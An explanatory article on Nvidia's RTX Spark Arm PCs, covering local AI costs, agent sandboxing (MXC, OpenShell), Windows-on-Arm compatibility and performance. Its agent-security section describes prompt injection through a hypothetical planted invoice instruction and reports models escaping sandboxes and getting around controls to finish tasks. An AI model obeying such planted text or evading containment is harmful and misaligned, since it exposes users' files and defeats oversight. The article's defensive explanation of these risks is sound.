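A higher power limit can also help. In *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, Hunt and Bowden (2026) found that image generation sped up by nearly 22% with the extra power and cooling of a desktop. That is a modest gain, given the desktop's much higher power rating.

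Memory also limits which image models the computer can run. Nvidia says FLUX.2, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, is 90 GB at full precision. It would fit on a machine with 128 GB of memory but would have to be heavily compressed to fit on one with less. Compressing all of it from 16 bits to 4 would reduce it to about 23 GB.

Walker describes an agent that turns a sketch into a picture and then an animation by controlling Photoshop and ComfyUI, a program for connecting image and video models. Other Nvidia software can then add frames to bring the clip up to 60 a second, which smooths the video without making it longer. The whole process can run on the PC.

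Owners can also fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, such as a company's past answers to customers. Walker recommends Unsloth, an open-source tool for this. Changing every parameter usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the software stores several extra numbers for each one. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 128 GB, slightly too much for these machines.

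The usual solution is to leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. The original model can stay compressed to four bits per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 GB plus some working memory. This is realistic on a 64 GB machine if the training examples are short.

Training a model from scratch is not realistic. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Repeating that training on the N1X would take more than 180 years, even at the chip's theoretical maximum speed for 16-bit numbers.

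### Are these "frontier models"?

Nvidia has said these PCs can run "frontier models." In the AI industry, that term normally means the most capable models in existence, and by that definition the claim is wrong.

NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) names several open-weight models released in August 2026. Qwen3.8-27B and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fit on a 32 GB machine when quantized to four bits. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model that can also process images, runs on the DGX Spark, so a 128 GB RTX Spark computer should have room for it. These models and the older GPT-OSS-120B are among the strongest candidates for the N1X in late 2026.

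The largest open-weight models do not fit in this computer's memory. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, would need 336 GB at four bits per parameter, and some later Chinese models have more than a trillion parameters. Nvidia's August list pairs GLM-5.3-Flash, another new model, with the DGX Station, a much larger machine with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

GPT-OSS-120B allows an unusually direct comparison with a cloud model, because OpenAI released this open model two days before GPT-5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, OpenAI reported 14.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 24.8% for GPT-5, both without tools such as web search. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the scores were much closer, at 80.1% and 85.7%. Both results are more than a year old, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.

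The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay might be longer, because developers of small models may tune them for well-known tests. A 128 GB machine can hold larger models than the 32 GB card Epoch considered, which should shorten the delay somewhat. If the estimate still roughly holds, an RTX Spark laptop can run models roughly as good as last year's best.

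Nvidia designed its own software around this gap between local models and the best ones. Switchyard, a tool that Walker describes, divides an agent's work between local and cloud models. Everyday tasks stay on the PC, while "advanced reasoning draws on cloud models".

### Does running models at home save money?

As Walker says, local use avoids the fees that cloud companies charge per token, but the buyer has to pay for the computer first. On 28 November 2026, the cheapest RTX Spark machine with 128 GB cost $5,999.99 in the makers' US stores, according to Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026).

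The fairest comparison is with the same model in the cloud. After its release in 2025, cloud companies commonly charged about $0.15 per million tokens that GPT-OSS-120B read and $0.60 per million that it wrote. Suppose the PC writes 55 tokens a second, as the DGX Spark did, without stopping:

55 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4.75 million tokens a day, worth $2.85

If the computer draws 150 watts and electricity costs $0.18 per kilowatt-hour, running it all day costs $0.65. The owner saves $2.20 a day and recovers $6,000 in about seven and a half years.

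An agent would save more, because it reads much more than it writes and the PC reads quickly. Suppose each task involves reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000. At the speeds Nvidia measured, the PC would need about 30 seconds per task, and the cloud company would charge $0.0036. The table also includes the same tasks at GPT-5's original price of $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written:

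| Use | Cloud fees avoided a day | Electricity a day | Time to recover $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, all day | $2.85 | $0.65 | 7.5 years |
| Agent tasks, all day | $10.49 | $0.65 | 1.7 years |
| Agent tasks, two hours a day | $0.87 | $0.05 | 20 years |
| Agent tasks at GPT-5's price, all day | $102 | $0.65 | 2 months |
| Agent tasks at GPT-5's price, two hours a day | $8.50 | $0.05 | 2 years |

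The last two rows are the best case for Nvidia, but they assume the local model does the work as well as GPT-5. If it makes more mistakes, the owner has to correct them or pay for the cloud model. The calculation also assumes the PC reads long prompts as quickly as short ones and uses no electricity when idle, so real savings would be smaller.

Handling several requests at once can improve the result by producing more tokens a day, though a mixture-of-experts model gains less than a dense one because different requests need different experts. Someone who would buy a Surface Laptop Ultra anyway only has to recover the $2,200 that Microsoft charges to go from 32 GB to 128 GB. Buyers can also run a large model at home for less than an N1X machine costs. AMD machines with 128 GB started at $3,499.99 on the same day in November. AMD's own Ryzen AI Halo cost $3,999 with a 2 TB drive, according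 to StorageReview's *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Review*.

Most people do not pay for AI by the token. A $20 monthly subscription would take 25 years to add up to $6,000.

A 128 GB machine can pay for itself if a developer runs agents on it day and night, but for almost everyone else, privacy is the better reason to run models locally. Walker points out that code and files can stay on the PC, which may be essential for a doctor or a lawyer. eWeek cautions that local AI still raises questions about what the computer stores or shares, and an agent that sends its harder tasks to a cloud model may send private files with them.

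## How are AI agents on these PCs kept within limits?

Nvidia and Microsoft sell RTX Spark computers as machines for agents that open files, operate programs and write code. Such an agent can send private files to a cloud model, delete the wrong folder or e-mail a contract to a stranger. In June, Nvidia acknowledged that agents had not spread more widely because people could not run them securely and privately on their main PCs.

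Windows normally gives a program the same access to files as the person who started it. That works reasonably well for a spreadsheet program, because its developers decided in advance what it would do. An agent, by contrast, often decides its next step while it is running. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's model often writes complex new code for each request, so nobody has checked the code before it runs.

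Documents can also mislead an agent. A language model receives the user's instructions and the files it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake text in a file for an instruction. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in web pages, e-mails or documents, which is called prompt injection. Nvidia's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026) calls it a real risk for agents that work with personal files and apps.

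### OpenClaw and Hermes Agent

Most of the companies' announcements mention two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Both can use a model on the PC or one in the cloud. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) says they can do jobs such as sorting an inbox, managing a calendar and reading documents.

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* page offers a Windows app that also takes requests by e-mail, WhatsApp, Telegram and other services. Hermes keeps a memory of earlier projects and writes its own "skills", reusable instructions for problems it has already solved. These features add to the risk, because every connected service is another way for a stranger's text to reach the agent, and a planted instruction saved in its memory could affect later tasks.

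Microsoft tried out its new limits on OpenClaw, an agent that acts with very little supervision. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft informally, and Microsoft then helped build a native Windows app for it, which it used to test the limits.

### What Windows provides

Microsoft's protections are identity, containment and policy. Identity lets Windows distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's. Containment means the agent runs in a restricted environment, often called a sandbox. The policy lists what the agent may use there, such as particular folders.

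Developers set these limits with Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. They write the policy, and Windows enforces it while the agent runs. If the agent tries to open a folder the policy doesn't allow, Windows blocks it, whether or not the model interpreted the rule correctly.

Microsoft announced two kinds of containment for the first preview:

- **Process isolation** puts a restricted boundary around a single program, for example a script the model has just written. It is fast and suits coding agents. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool already uses it.
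- **Session isolation** runs the agent under a separate user account, away from the owner's desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse. It suits long jobs, and the separate account makes it clear in the records who did what. The initial version has no interactive desktop, which rules out agents that work by clicking through programs on a screen.

Microsoft also plans to run riskier agents in micro-VMs, very small virtual computers that the processor's hardware helps to separate from the rest of the PC. Microsoft says it is doing this because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

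### What OpenShell adds

OpenShell is Nvidia's open-source software for running agents. On Windows, it uses MXC to contain them and adds ways to create and manage policies, choose between models and disguise personal details.

Nvidia divides OpenShell into a sandbox, a policy engine and a privacy router. The agent starts with no permissions. The policy engine checks the agent's actions against rules that the user can change while the agent is running. OpenShell also keeps a record of what happened. The privacy router directs each query to a model. It can keep private queries on a local model, or replace personal information before a query goes to the cloud.

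Nvidia compares this to browser tabs. A web page in one tab cannot freely read the pages in the others, and the browser decides whether the page may use the camera. Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, describes the controls as "structurally enforced rather than behaviorally requested". For example, they can block a model's access to a folder of tax returns instead of relying on the model to obey an instruction to leave them alone.

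### An example: sorting invoices

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an agent to sort 200 invoices by customer and e-mail a summary to her accountant. She has given it access to one folder and chosen a local model. With both layers working as the companies describe, the task could go like this:

| What the agent tries to do | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the PDFs in the Invoices folder | Allowed | Windows opens them |
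| Look for a missing invoice in the Tax folder | Not on the list | Windows refuses |
| Move the invoices into subfolders | Allowed inside Invoices | The agent continues without asking |
| Run a script it wrote to add up the totals | Allowed in the sandbox | The script has the same limits as the agent |
| Ask a model what an unclear invoice is for | Local model only | The text stays on the PC |
| E-mail the summary | Ask first | The owner checks the text and the recipient |

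The agent does not ask for approval before each step because that would take too much of her time. Opening and moving 200 files takes 400 actions, and approving each one in five seconds would take her more than half an hour. She would probably stop reading the requests well before the end. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) gives a similar example from programming, in which a developer lets an agent edit and test freely in one project but keeps the rest of the system off limits.

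Sending an e-mail is different, because she cannot take it back. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow" for sensitive actions, but whether the agent asks for confirmation depends on how its developer and user have set it up.

In this example only the summary leaves the PC, and it goes to the accountant and the e-mail providers that carry it. If the owner also allows a cloud model, OpenShell can disguise personal details in the query before sending it. "Maria Keller owes €4,310 for the roof repair at 12 Mill Lane" might become "Person A owes €4,310 for the roof repair at Address B". The cloud company would still receive the amount and the kind of work, which might be enough for someone who knows the customer to recognise her. The software can also disguise only the details it detects, and it may miss an unusual one, such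 as a customer number.

Suppose one of the PDFs contains a planted instruction to send all the invoices to an unknown address. The sandbox still protects the Tax folder, but it offers less protection for the invoices, because the agent needs access to both them and the e-mail account to do its task. The last safeguard may then be the owner checking the recipient. A rule that allows messages only to the accountant would be safer, since it doesn't depend on the owner noticing the wrong address.

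### What had shipped by December 2026?

The Windows layer was unfinished when Microsoft announced it, and it was still an early preview in August. In notes published with the MXC code at that time, Microsoft warned that some of the policies it generated were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Microsoft uses "security boundary" to mean a barrier that it is normally prepared to defend with security updates. Developers could therefore use MXC to reduce accidents, but not yet rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

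Two functions that matter in the invoice example were missing on Windows in August. A developer could list the folders an agent was allowed to use, but could not allow all of Documents and then exclude Tax. MXC could not yet block outgoing connections or limit them to particular servers, although in June Microsoft had presented control over network domains as part of process isolation. Developers could send the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on network requests, and filter it there.

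Nvidia's layer, OpenShell, was also changing quickly. In May, Nvidia's *Support Matrix* listed it as supported on Linux for x86 and Arm processors. Windows support was experimental, ran through Microsoft's Linux subsystem and covered only x86, which excluded Arm computers like these. In its June post, Nvidia advertised sandboxing on native Windows as "now available", but said it was still working with Microsoft on OpenShell for Windows.

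This is the latest known status of each part:

| Part | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| MXC process isolation | Early preview, for Windows 11 version 24H2 or later | August 2026 |
| MXC session isolation | Experimental, needs a Windows Insider test version | August 2026 |
| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental | August 2026 |
| OpenShell | "Broadly available", according to Nvidia | September 2026 |
| OpenShell in Hermes Agent | Added, according to Nvidia | October 2026 |
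| OpenShell in Perplexity's Windows app | Beta promised for that week | 1 December 2026 |

The September description comes from an Nvidia press release, reposted on a Windows forum as *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Secure Agents*. The release is largely about data centres, so "broadly available" is weak evidence that the Windows version is mature. OpenShell on Windows also depends on MXC for containment, so unless Microsoft has fixed the problems it listed in August, OpenShell's rules may restrict agents less in practice than their wording suggests.

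OpenClaw's Windows app has used MXC since June, when Microsoft said that OpenClaw and Hermes would also integrate OpenShell. Rastogi reported on 28 October that Hermes had added it, and Nvidia named Hermes's developer, Nous Research, among OpenShell's adopters on 1 December. It is less clear whether OpenClaw has added it. Nvidia's post before the laptop launch, reprinted as *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*, promised better security through OpenShell and MXC for a group of agents that included OpenClaw and Hermes, but the promise appeared under the heading "new and upcoming".

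Users can also run either agent with OpenShell through NemoClaw, an Nvidia package that sets up the agent, the sandbox and a suitable local model together. On Windows it runs through the Linux subsystem. Nvidia's *Release Notes* still describe it as an early preview, and by the autumn its latest version was only 0.0.145.

### Are the limits on by default?

An agent's developer has to build in MXC or OpenShell to sandbox it, because Windows does not do this automatically for every agent. Without either, an agent normally runs with its owner's full access, even on an RTX Spark computer. OpenShell denies access by default, but only to agents running inside it. It is unclear whether Hermes uses OpenShell from the first launch or only after the user turns it on, so a new owner should check the settings before connecting an e-mail account.

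In May, Microsoft promised in *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) that users would choose when and how agents act for them and would have controls showing what the agents can access. A company's IT department can also use Microsoft's management tools to require MXC and set file rules for employees' agents.

Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program included with Windows, is the protection that reaches the most people. Microsoft says Defender detects prompt injection in real time for all Windows customers. Because it looks for signs of an attack, it may miss a new one, and it cannot detect when an agent has simply misinterpreted its owner's instructions.

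### What do outside experts think?

Analysts generally favor enforcing limits outside the agent. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* argued that agents need containment, identity and management before anyone can seriously discuss trusting them. Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, also supported this approach in March but asked whether businesses wanted Nvidia's heavy infrastructure along with it.

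Foley (2026), who has covered Microsoft for decades, was more reserved in *Build 2026*. In June she found the details of how the protections would appear in Windows 11 "vague". All three judged the design and the announcements, but none tested whether the protections hold.

Such tests would be useful because an agent can break rules without an attacker or any wish to cause harm. Nvidia's September release refers to recent security incidents in which agents got around application-layer controls to finish the tasks people had given them. Nvidia's protections for data centres include Sentry, a watchdog that can isolate a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. Sentry runs on a separate BlueField-4 data-centre processor, which these laptops do not have.

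### What does running locally protect?

If a file never leaves the PC, an AI company cannot store it, train on it or lose it in a data breach. Users therefore do not have to trust a cloud provider's promises to protect the file from these risks.

The privacy benefit of a local agent holds only while the whole task stays on the PC. Hermes can use Switchyard, Nvidia's tool for dividing work between local and cloud models, which Walker presents as a way to manage cloud costs. OpenShell's router is meant to follow the user's privacy rules. These aims can conflict, because a difficult legal question may need a stronger cloud model even though its owner doesn't want to send it off the PC. An owner who cares mainly about privacy is better off forbidding cloud models for certain folders and accepting weaker answers. If someone instructs Hermes over Telegram or WhatsApp, the request and the reply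 also pass through that service, even if the model runs locally.

The commentary *The agent boundary moves onto the PC* separates this familiar privacy argument from Nvidia's newer claim to control what an agent does. A local agent can delete a folder just as a cloud agent can, and a planted instruction works on either. Running locally may make mistakes more likely if the owner has to use a smaller model that is worse at following complicated instructions.

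Microsoft has already learned from its Recall feature that storing data on the PC is not enough to satisfy buyers. Recall keeps a searchable record, on the PC itself, of what has appeared on the screen. Foley recalls that Microsoft's attempt to use the feature to sell Copilot+ PCs stalled after experts warned that it was a security risk. An agent with a lasting memory and access to e-mail keeps similar information in one place and can also act on it.

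## Do existing Windows programs and games run on it?

Most existing Windows programs run on RTX Spark computers, including many that their developers never adapted for Arm. Many games run too, but some popular online games may not start. Huang promised more at the June unveiling, where he said RTX Spark would handle "every application that Windows has ever run," according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Now Has a Laptop Chip*.

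### How Prism works

Prism translates a program while it is running. Suppose a photo editor is brightening a picture with 12 million pixels. The editor's x86 instructions for one pixel might load a value from memory, add 20, store the result and move on to the next pixel. When the editor first reaches these instructions, Prism translates the whole block into Arm instructions, and the processor runs the translation. Prism can then reuse the translation for the other pixels.

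Windows also saves the translated blocks for later. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, Windows stores them separately for each component of a program, so another program that uses the same component can use them the first time it starts.

Emulation still slows programs down. Translating the code takes time, and the Arm version of a block of code is often longer than the original. One reason is that an x86 processor largely preserves the order in which one core's changes to memory become visible to the others. An Arm processor can rearrange that order to save time, so an emulator may have to add instructions that enforce it.

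Nvidia claims that Prism adds only 5 to 10% to the CPU's work, according to The Shortcut's *Surface Laptop Ultra hands-on review*. At that rate, a calculation that takes 60 seconds in a native Arm program would take 63 to 66 seconds under emulation. Loading seems to slow down more. Barr (2026), in *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Review*, found that some demanding programs, especially games, took longer to load than on x86 PCs, even after the first time, so the saved translations evidently do not remove the whole delay.

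Once a game has loaded, emulation may matter less, because Prism translates only the CPU's part of the work. The GPU draws the picture using instructions prepared by Nvidia's driver. A game whose speed depends mostly on the GPU should therefore lose little, but a strategy game that simulates thousands of soldiers on the CPU could lose much more.

Until December 2025, Prism could not translate some newer x86 instructions. The most important were AVX and AVX2, which perform the same calculation on several numbers at once. Programs that use them can now run, but Prism may have to replace one instruction with several. For example, one AVX2 instruction can add eight pairs of 32-bit numbers, while an Arm instruction on the N1X can add only four, so Prism needs at least two.

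Sweetgall (2025), in *Windows on Arm runs more apps and games with new Prism update*, gave the music program Ableton Live 12 as an example. Its installer used to stop with an error because it found no AVX support, but after the update the program installed and ran. Windows turns the new instructions on automatically for 64-bit programs, but users have to enable them for 32-bit ones. Microsoft originally tuned the Prism emulator for Qualcomm's processors and announced in May 2026 that it had also tuned it for the N1X.

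### Why drivers need an Arm version

A driver is software that lets Windows control hardware, such as a printer. Some antivirus and anti-cheat programs also install drivers to monitor other software.

Ordinary programs run in user mode, where they can normally access only their own memory and must go through Windows for everything else. Many drivers run in kernel mode, alongside the core of Windows, with direct access to the hardware and all memory.

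Prism supports only user-mode programs. It depends on the Windows kernel, and a kernel-mode driver is effectively part of that kernel because it calls the kernel's functions directly and shares its data. The kernel on an RTX Spark computer is Arm code, so its drivers must be too, and a faster processor does not make up for an Arm driver that a company has not supplied.

### What failed on the 2024 Copilot+ PCs?

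Microsoft introduced its Prism emulator in June 2024 with the first Copilot+ PCs, which had Qualcomm chips. Microsoft (2024) told game developers that Prism would make a large back catalogue of games available, but buyers soon found that some games did not run.

Samsung published a list of software that did not work on its own Copilot+ laptop, including many security programs, several Adobe programs and Google Drive, according to Tom's Guide's *Copilot+ PCs won’t run various apps and games at launch*. Thurrott's *Snapdragon X Copilot+ PC* reported that only Google Drive failed in a first round of installations, but that it was important to the reviewer. Android Authority found that most VPN apps, which send internet traffic through another company's servers for privacy or to reach a workplace network, did not work. The chat program Discord ran but kept pausing.

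Games did worse. Digital Trends reported that one reviewer could run *Overwatch 2* only in a window of at most 1,200 by 800 pixels, although a Microsoft-supported compatibility database rated the game "Perfect". The racing game *Dirt 5* ran at 19 frames a second. Most players want at least 30, and 60 for fast games.

The research firm Omdia analysed tests of about 1,300 games by players and developers and found that 55% ran smoothly, according to ChannelNews' *Windows On Arm Reported Not To Be Ready For PC Gaming*. The tested games were only about 1% of the roughly 110,000 on Steam, the largest PC game store. Volunteers chose which games to test, so the share that ran smoothly across the whole store could have been quite different.

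The failures had several causes, and Nvidia does not face all of them. ChannelNews partly blamed Qualcomm's immature graphics drivers. Nvidia has written Windows graphics drivers for about 30 years, and game studios already test their games on its hardware, although its Windows driver for Arm is new. AVX support has removed another obstacle. Google has since released an Arm version of Drive, and some large VPN companies have released Arm versions of their apps.

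Thurrott's *Microsoft Touts Windows on Arm Ahead of Nvidia RTX Spark* reports that Microsoft counted more than 7,000 verified apps and games for Windows on Arm before the RTX Spark launch. The article argues that compatibility has been excellent from the beginning and that buyers' view of it is outdated. That overstates compatibility on the 2024 machines, given Thurrott's own trouble with Google Drive. The *Overwatch 2* rating is another reason not to rely on a compatibility list alone.

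### Anti-cheat software

A common way to cheat in an online shooter is to read opponents' positions from the game's memory and show them through walls. Anti-cheat software looks for programs that do this. Some cheat makers hide their programs in kernel mode, where an ordinary program cannot see them, so several anti-cheat systems run there too.

They therefore need Arm drivers. The game might run well under Prism, but without working anti-cheat software, it will not start or the player will be unable to connect to its servers. MacRumors (2024) named *Fortnite* and *League of Legends* as games that failed on Copilot+ PCs for this reason. *League of Legends* runs on modest x86 computers, so a better GPU would not have helped.

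Nvidia and Microsoft worked with the companies that make this software. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that they were also seeking Arm support for digital rights management, which checks that a player has a legitimate copy of a game. Visitors could play *Fortnite* and *Naraka: Bladepoint* at Nvidia's demonstrations. MySmartPrice's *Hands-On with Gaming on NVIDIA’s RTX Spark Laptops at Computex 2026* described working anti-cheat software as more important to competitive players than any frame rate.

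Electronic Arts (EA) has its own anti-cheat system, Javelin. Nvidia announced in August that it was working with EA on an Arm version, and named the racing game *F1 25*. TweakTown's *RTX Spark laptops will launch with support for EA's Javelin Anticheat* also named *Battlefield 6* and *EA Sports FC 26*.

Riot's games are the most important uncertain case. Microsoft said in May that *League of Legends* and *Valorant* were coming to RTX Spark. But Riot's anti-cheat system, Vanguard, still did not support Windows on Arm when 91mobiles' *NVIDIA’s RTX Spark made me believe in ARM gaming* described a pre-launch demonstration.

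This is the latest known status of each system:

| Anti-cheat system | Example games | Status on RTX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Anti-Cheat | *Fortnite*, *Elden Ring* | Supported; *Fortnite* ran in demonstrations |
| BattlEye | Various online shooters | Supported, according to Microsoft |
| NetEase's own system | *Naraka: Bladepoint* | Promised for launch; the game ran in a demonstration |
| EA Javelin | *F1 25*, *Battlefield 6* | Promised for launch |
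| Riot Vanguard | *Valorant*, *League of Legends* | Promised, but not working before launch |

On 15 October, the day before the laptops went on sale, Chiappetta still listed "Some Anti-Cheat Incompatibility" among the drawbacks. Even when an anti-cheat company supports Arm, a game may still not work, because the studio usually has to include the Arm version of the anti-cheat software in its game. Anyone who mainly plays one online game should check with its publisher before buying, particularly if that game is *Valorant* or *League of Legends*.

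### How well do games run?

Single-player games usually have no anti-cheat software, so they depend mostly on the GPU, its driver and Prism. Early demonstrations of these games went well. In June, Gizmodo tried the action game *Pragmata*, running under Prism, on a pre-production Surface Laptop Ultra and saw about 60 frames a second, without stuttering or graphics errors.

Nvidia also helped the Finnish studio Remedy make a native version of *Alan Wake 2*, one of the most demanding PC games. PC Gamer's *This is me playing Alan Wake 2's native Arm build* found little difference between playing it and playing *Pragmata* or an Indiana Jones game under emulation, which fits the idea that emulation matters less when the GPU does most of the processing. However, Nvidia chose the games and watched the reviewer closely to stop anyone looking through the settings. Gizbot could not tell which graphics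 preset a demonstration used, but noticed that DLSS and frame generation were on.

DLSS is Nvidia's collection of AI techniques for making games look smoother or more detailed. With upscaling, the game draws each frame at a lower resolution and a neural network enlarges it. Frame generation adds AI-made frames between the ones the game has drawn.

Both matter for Nvidia's main gaming claim. As Wccftech reported it, RTX Spark can run the latest big-budget games at 1440p (2,560 by 1,440 pixels) and 100 frames a second. Wccftech treated DLSS and frame generation as a further improvement on that speed, while Notebookcheck wrote that Nvidia's 1440p performance depended on them. The difference is enormous, as a calculation for 100 displayed frames a second shows:

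| Setting | Pixels drawn per frame | Frames drawn a second | Pixels drawn a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DLSS | 3.7 million | 100 | 369 million |
| Upscaling from 1,707 × 960 | 1.6 million | 100 | 164 million |
| The same, with one generated frame for each drawn frame | 1.6 million | 50 | 82 million |
| Upscaling from 1,280 × 720, with three generated frames for each drawn frame | 0.9 million | 25 | 23 million |

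With the last setting, the GPU draws a sixteenth as many pixels as it would without DLSS. Its total workload shrinks by a smaller factor, because upscaling and frame generation also take work. Still, a claim of 100 frames a second means little without the settings.

Generated frames also cannot make a game respond faster. If the GPU draws 25 frames a second, the game can show the effect of a button press only once every 40 milliseconds, compared with every 10 milliseconds at 100 drawn frames a second. The motion may look smooth while the controls feel slow. This is a minor problem in an adventure game but a serious one in a competitive shooter.

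In the *Pragmata* demonstration, an N1X laptop reached about 60 frames a second with DLSS upscaling, and would have been slower at the same resolution without it. If the GPU drew all 60 frames itself, adding one generated frame for each would bring the display close to 120. This makes Nvidia's claim believable with upscaling and frame generation, but doubtful without them in demanding games, though one game on an unfinished laptop is not enough evidence to be sure.

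Nvidia's comparison with the laptop version of the RTX 5070 is a reasonable estimate of the N1X's graphics speed. In July, Tom's Hardware also mentioned a claim that the N1X matches the desktop RTX 4070. The two comparisons conflict because the desktop card is considerably faster than the laptop RTX 5070 and can use up to 200 watts by itself.

Tom's Hardware was less impressed when it tested the finished Surface Laptop Ultra in October, concluding that gaming "isn't its strong suit" even in the most expensive version. This is partly because the N1X's GPU has less memory bandwidth than the laptop RTX 5070 and shares it with the CPU. The two processors also share one power budget, which Wccftech put at 110 watts for the Surface Laptop Ultra, although Nvidia's published range for laptops ends at 80. Most games depend heavily on the speed of one or two CPU cores. Chiappetta found this speed to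 be a weakness of the N1X, and emulation reduces it further.

Chiappetta nevertheless called the chip's GPU performance "class-leading". Both verdicts can be right, because the N1X has very strong graphics for a chip that combines a CPU and GPU but is less attractive than a gaming laptop at the same price. Windows Central's *The Surface Laptop Ultra has an RTX Blackwell GPU* had reached a similar conclusion before the launch. The site said the laptop had enough power for games but did not recommend it to PC gamers.

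More native games could narrow the gap. Sega has promised its fighting game *Virtua Fighter Crossroads* and later titles for RTX Spark, according to Gizmodo, which also lists Capcom and Konami among Nvidia's partners. Ubisoft is bringing *Anno 117*, and Embark is bringing *ARC Raiders*. But promised support may not mean a native version, because a game that runs well under Prism also counts as supported.

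Older games can also have problems with OpenGL, an older system for drawing graphics. Microsoft warns in its *ARM-based Surface devices FAQ* that games will not work if they need a version above 3.3. Microsoft's general advice on Arm PCs does not include this limit. The limit probably comes from the drivers for earlier Arm chips, because Nvidia's Windows drivers have supported newer versions of OpenGL for many years.

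### Work programs, printers and VPNs

Work software is better supported than games. Microsoft Office, Chrome, Zoom and Slack have native Arm versions. So do Photoshop, Premiere, the 3D program Blender, the video editor DaVinci Resolve and the music program Cubase. People who mostly use these programs may never notice that they have an Arm computer.

Other professional programs depend on Prism. MATLAB, which engineers and scientists use for calculations, has official support from its makers on Windows on Arm under emulation. The Shortcut tried an emulated version of Unreal Engine 5, a program for making games, and moved smoothly through a virtual landscape five kilometres square. That is demanding, but the GPU does much of the work, so a long MATLAB calculation on the CPU would be a harder test of Prism.

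Plug-ins, small additions that many musicians and video editors buy separately, can complicate the move to a native program because a fully native Arm program cannot load an x86 plug-in directly. NVIDIA's *Port Your Windows Application to RTX Spark* describes a compromise called ARM64EC, which lets developers convert the parts that need speed and keep older x86 components in the same program. Nvidia says more than 100 software companies have adopted the platform. Anyone with many old plug-ins should still check each one, because the main program may work while an important plug-in does not.

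The biggest risks are programs and devices that need their own drivers:

| Software or device | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Printers | Most work, but the manufacturer's installer may fail |
| Scanners, audio equipment and other devices | Work if Windows includes a driver or the manufacturer offers one for Arm |
| VPNs | Need an Arm version if they install a driver |
| Antivirus programs | Some cannot be installed; Microsoft's own works |
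| Virtual machines and CD or DVD tools | May need Arm drivers |
| Screen readers and other assistive software | Varies; the screen reader NVDA has an updated version |

Microsoft's *Windows Arm-based PCs FAQ* says Arm PCs support most printers, including those that support the Mopria printing standard. Owners can check whether a printer is certified on Mopria's website. If the manufacturer's installer fails, Microsoft's *Problems adding or installing printers on ARM PCs* advises adding the printer through Windows settings. Asus, which sells RTX Spark computers, warns in its notes on Arm laptops that a driver made only for x86 will not work properly.

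An office could therefore move its documents and spreadsheets to RTX Spark without trouble but find that its old label printer no longer works. Companies should test their VPN and security software before ordering many machines, because employees may not be able to connect to the company network without it.

RTX Spark runs most current Windows programs, as long as they do not need a driver that exists only for x86. Huang's claim about every Windows application is false if taken literally. Microsoft lists one of its own programs, Windows Fax and Scan, as unavailable on Arm PCs. Windows 11 also cannot run the 16-bit programs that many people used in the early 1990s, even on an x86 computer.

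Barr liked the Surface Laptop Ultra very much but listed software bugs and emulation problems among its drawbacks. Those are serious problems for a computer that can cost $5,900, but a video editor who uses Premiere all day has much less to worry about than someone who depends on several small, old utilities.

### Can it run Linux?

RTX Spark computers can run Linux programs inside Windows through Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux. This is useful because developers write many AI tools for Linux first. The programs generally have to be Arm versions, as on any other Arm computer.

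It is less clear whether an owner can replace Windows with Linux. Linux works well on the closely related GB10 chip in the DGX Spark, so the processor is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But a laptop also needs Linux drivers for its touchpad, speakers, camera and Wi-Fi, and it has to manage its battery and wake reliably from sleep. Nvidia's Linux software for the DGX Spark, a small desktop, does not provide all of that.

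Replacing Windows with Linux would also leave fewer games to play. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's working with all the anti-cheat vendors to make competive games work* notes that *Fortnite*, *Battlefield*, *Valorant* and *FC 26* do not run on Linux, mainly because of their anti-cheat software. For someone who wants Linux as the main operating system and doesn't need a laptop, a DGX Spark is the safer choice.

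## How fast is it, and how long does the battery last?

RTX Spark laptops have unusually fast graphics for thin computers, and they keep most of that speed on battery power. The CPU is less impressive, especially when a program can use only one core. Reviewers disagree about whether the battery lasts long enough.

Several sites published full benchmarks of the N1X on 15 October 2026, the day before the first laptops went on sale. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* concluded that Apple won on the CPU, while Nvidia's GPU scored above the top of the site's charts. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* called the chip "a beast, but not at everything". That verdict covers only speed, because the embargo still barred the site from publishing the Surface Laptop Ultra's battery life or temperatures. A month later, Hardawar's *Surface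 Laptop Ultra review* (2026) judged the laptop the most powerful Surface so far but still behind Apple.

### The speed of one core

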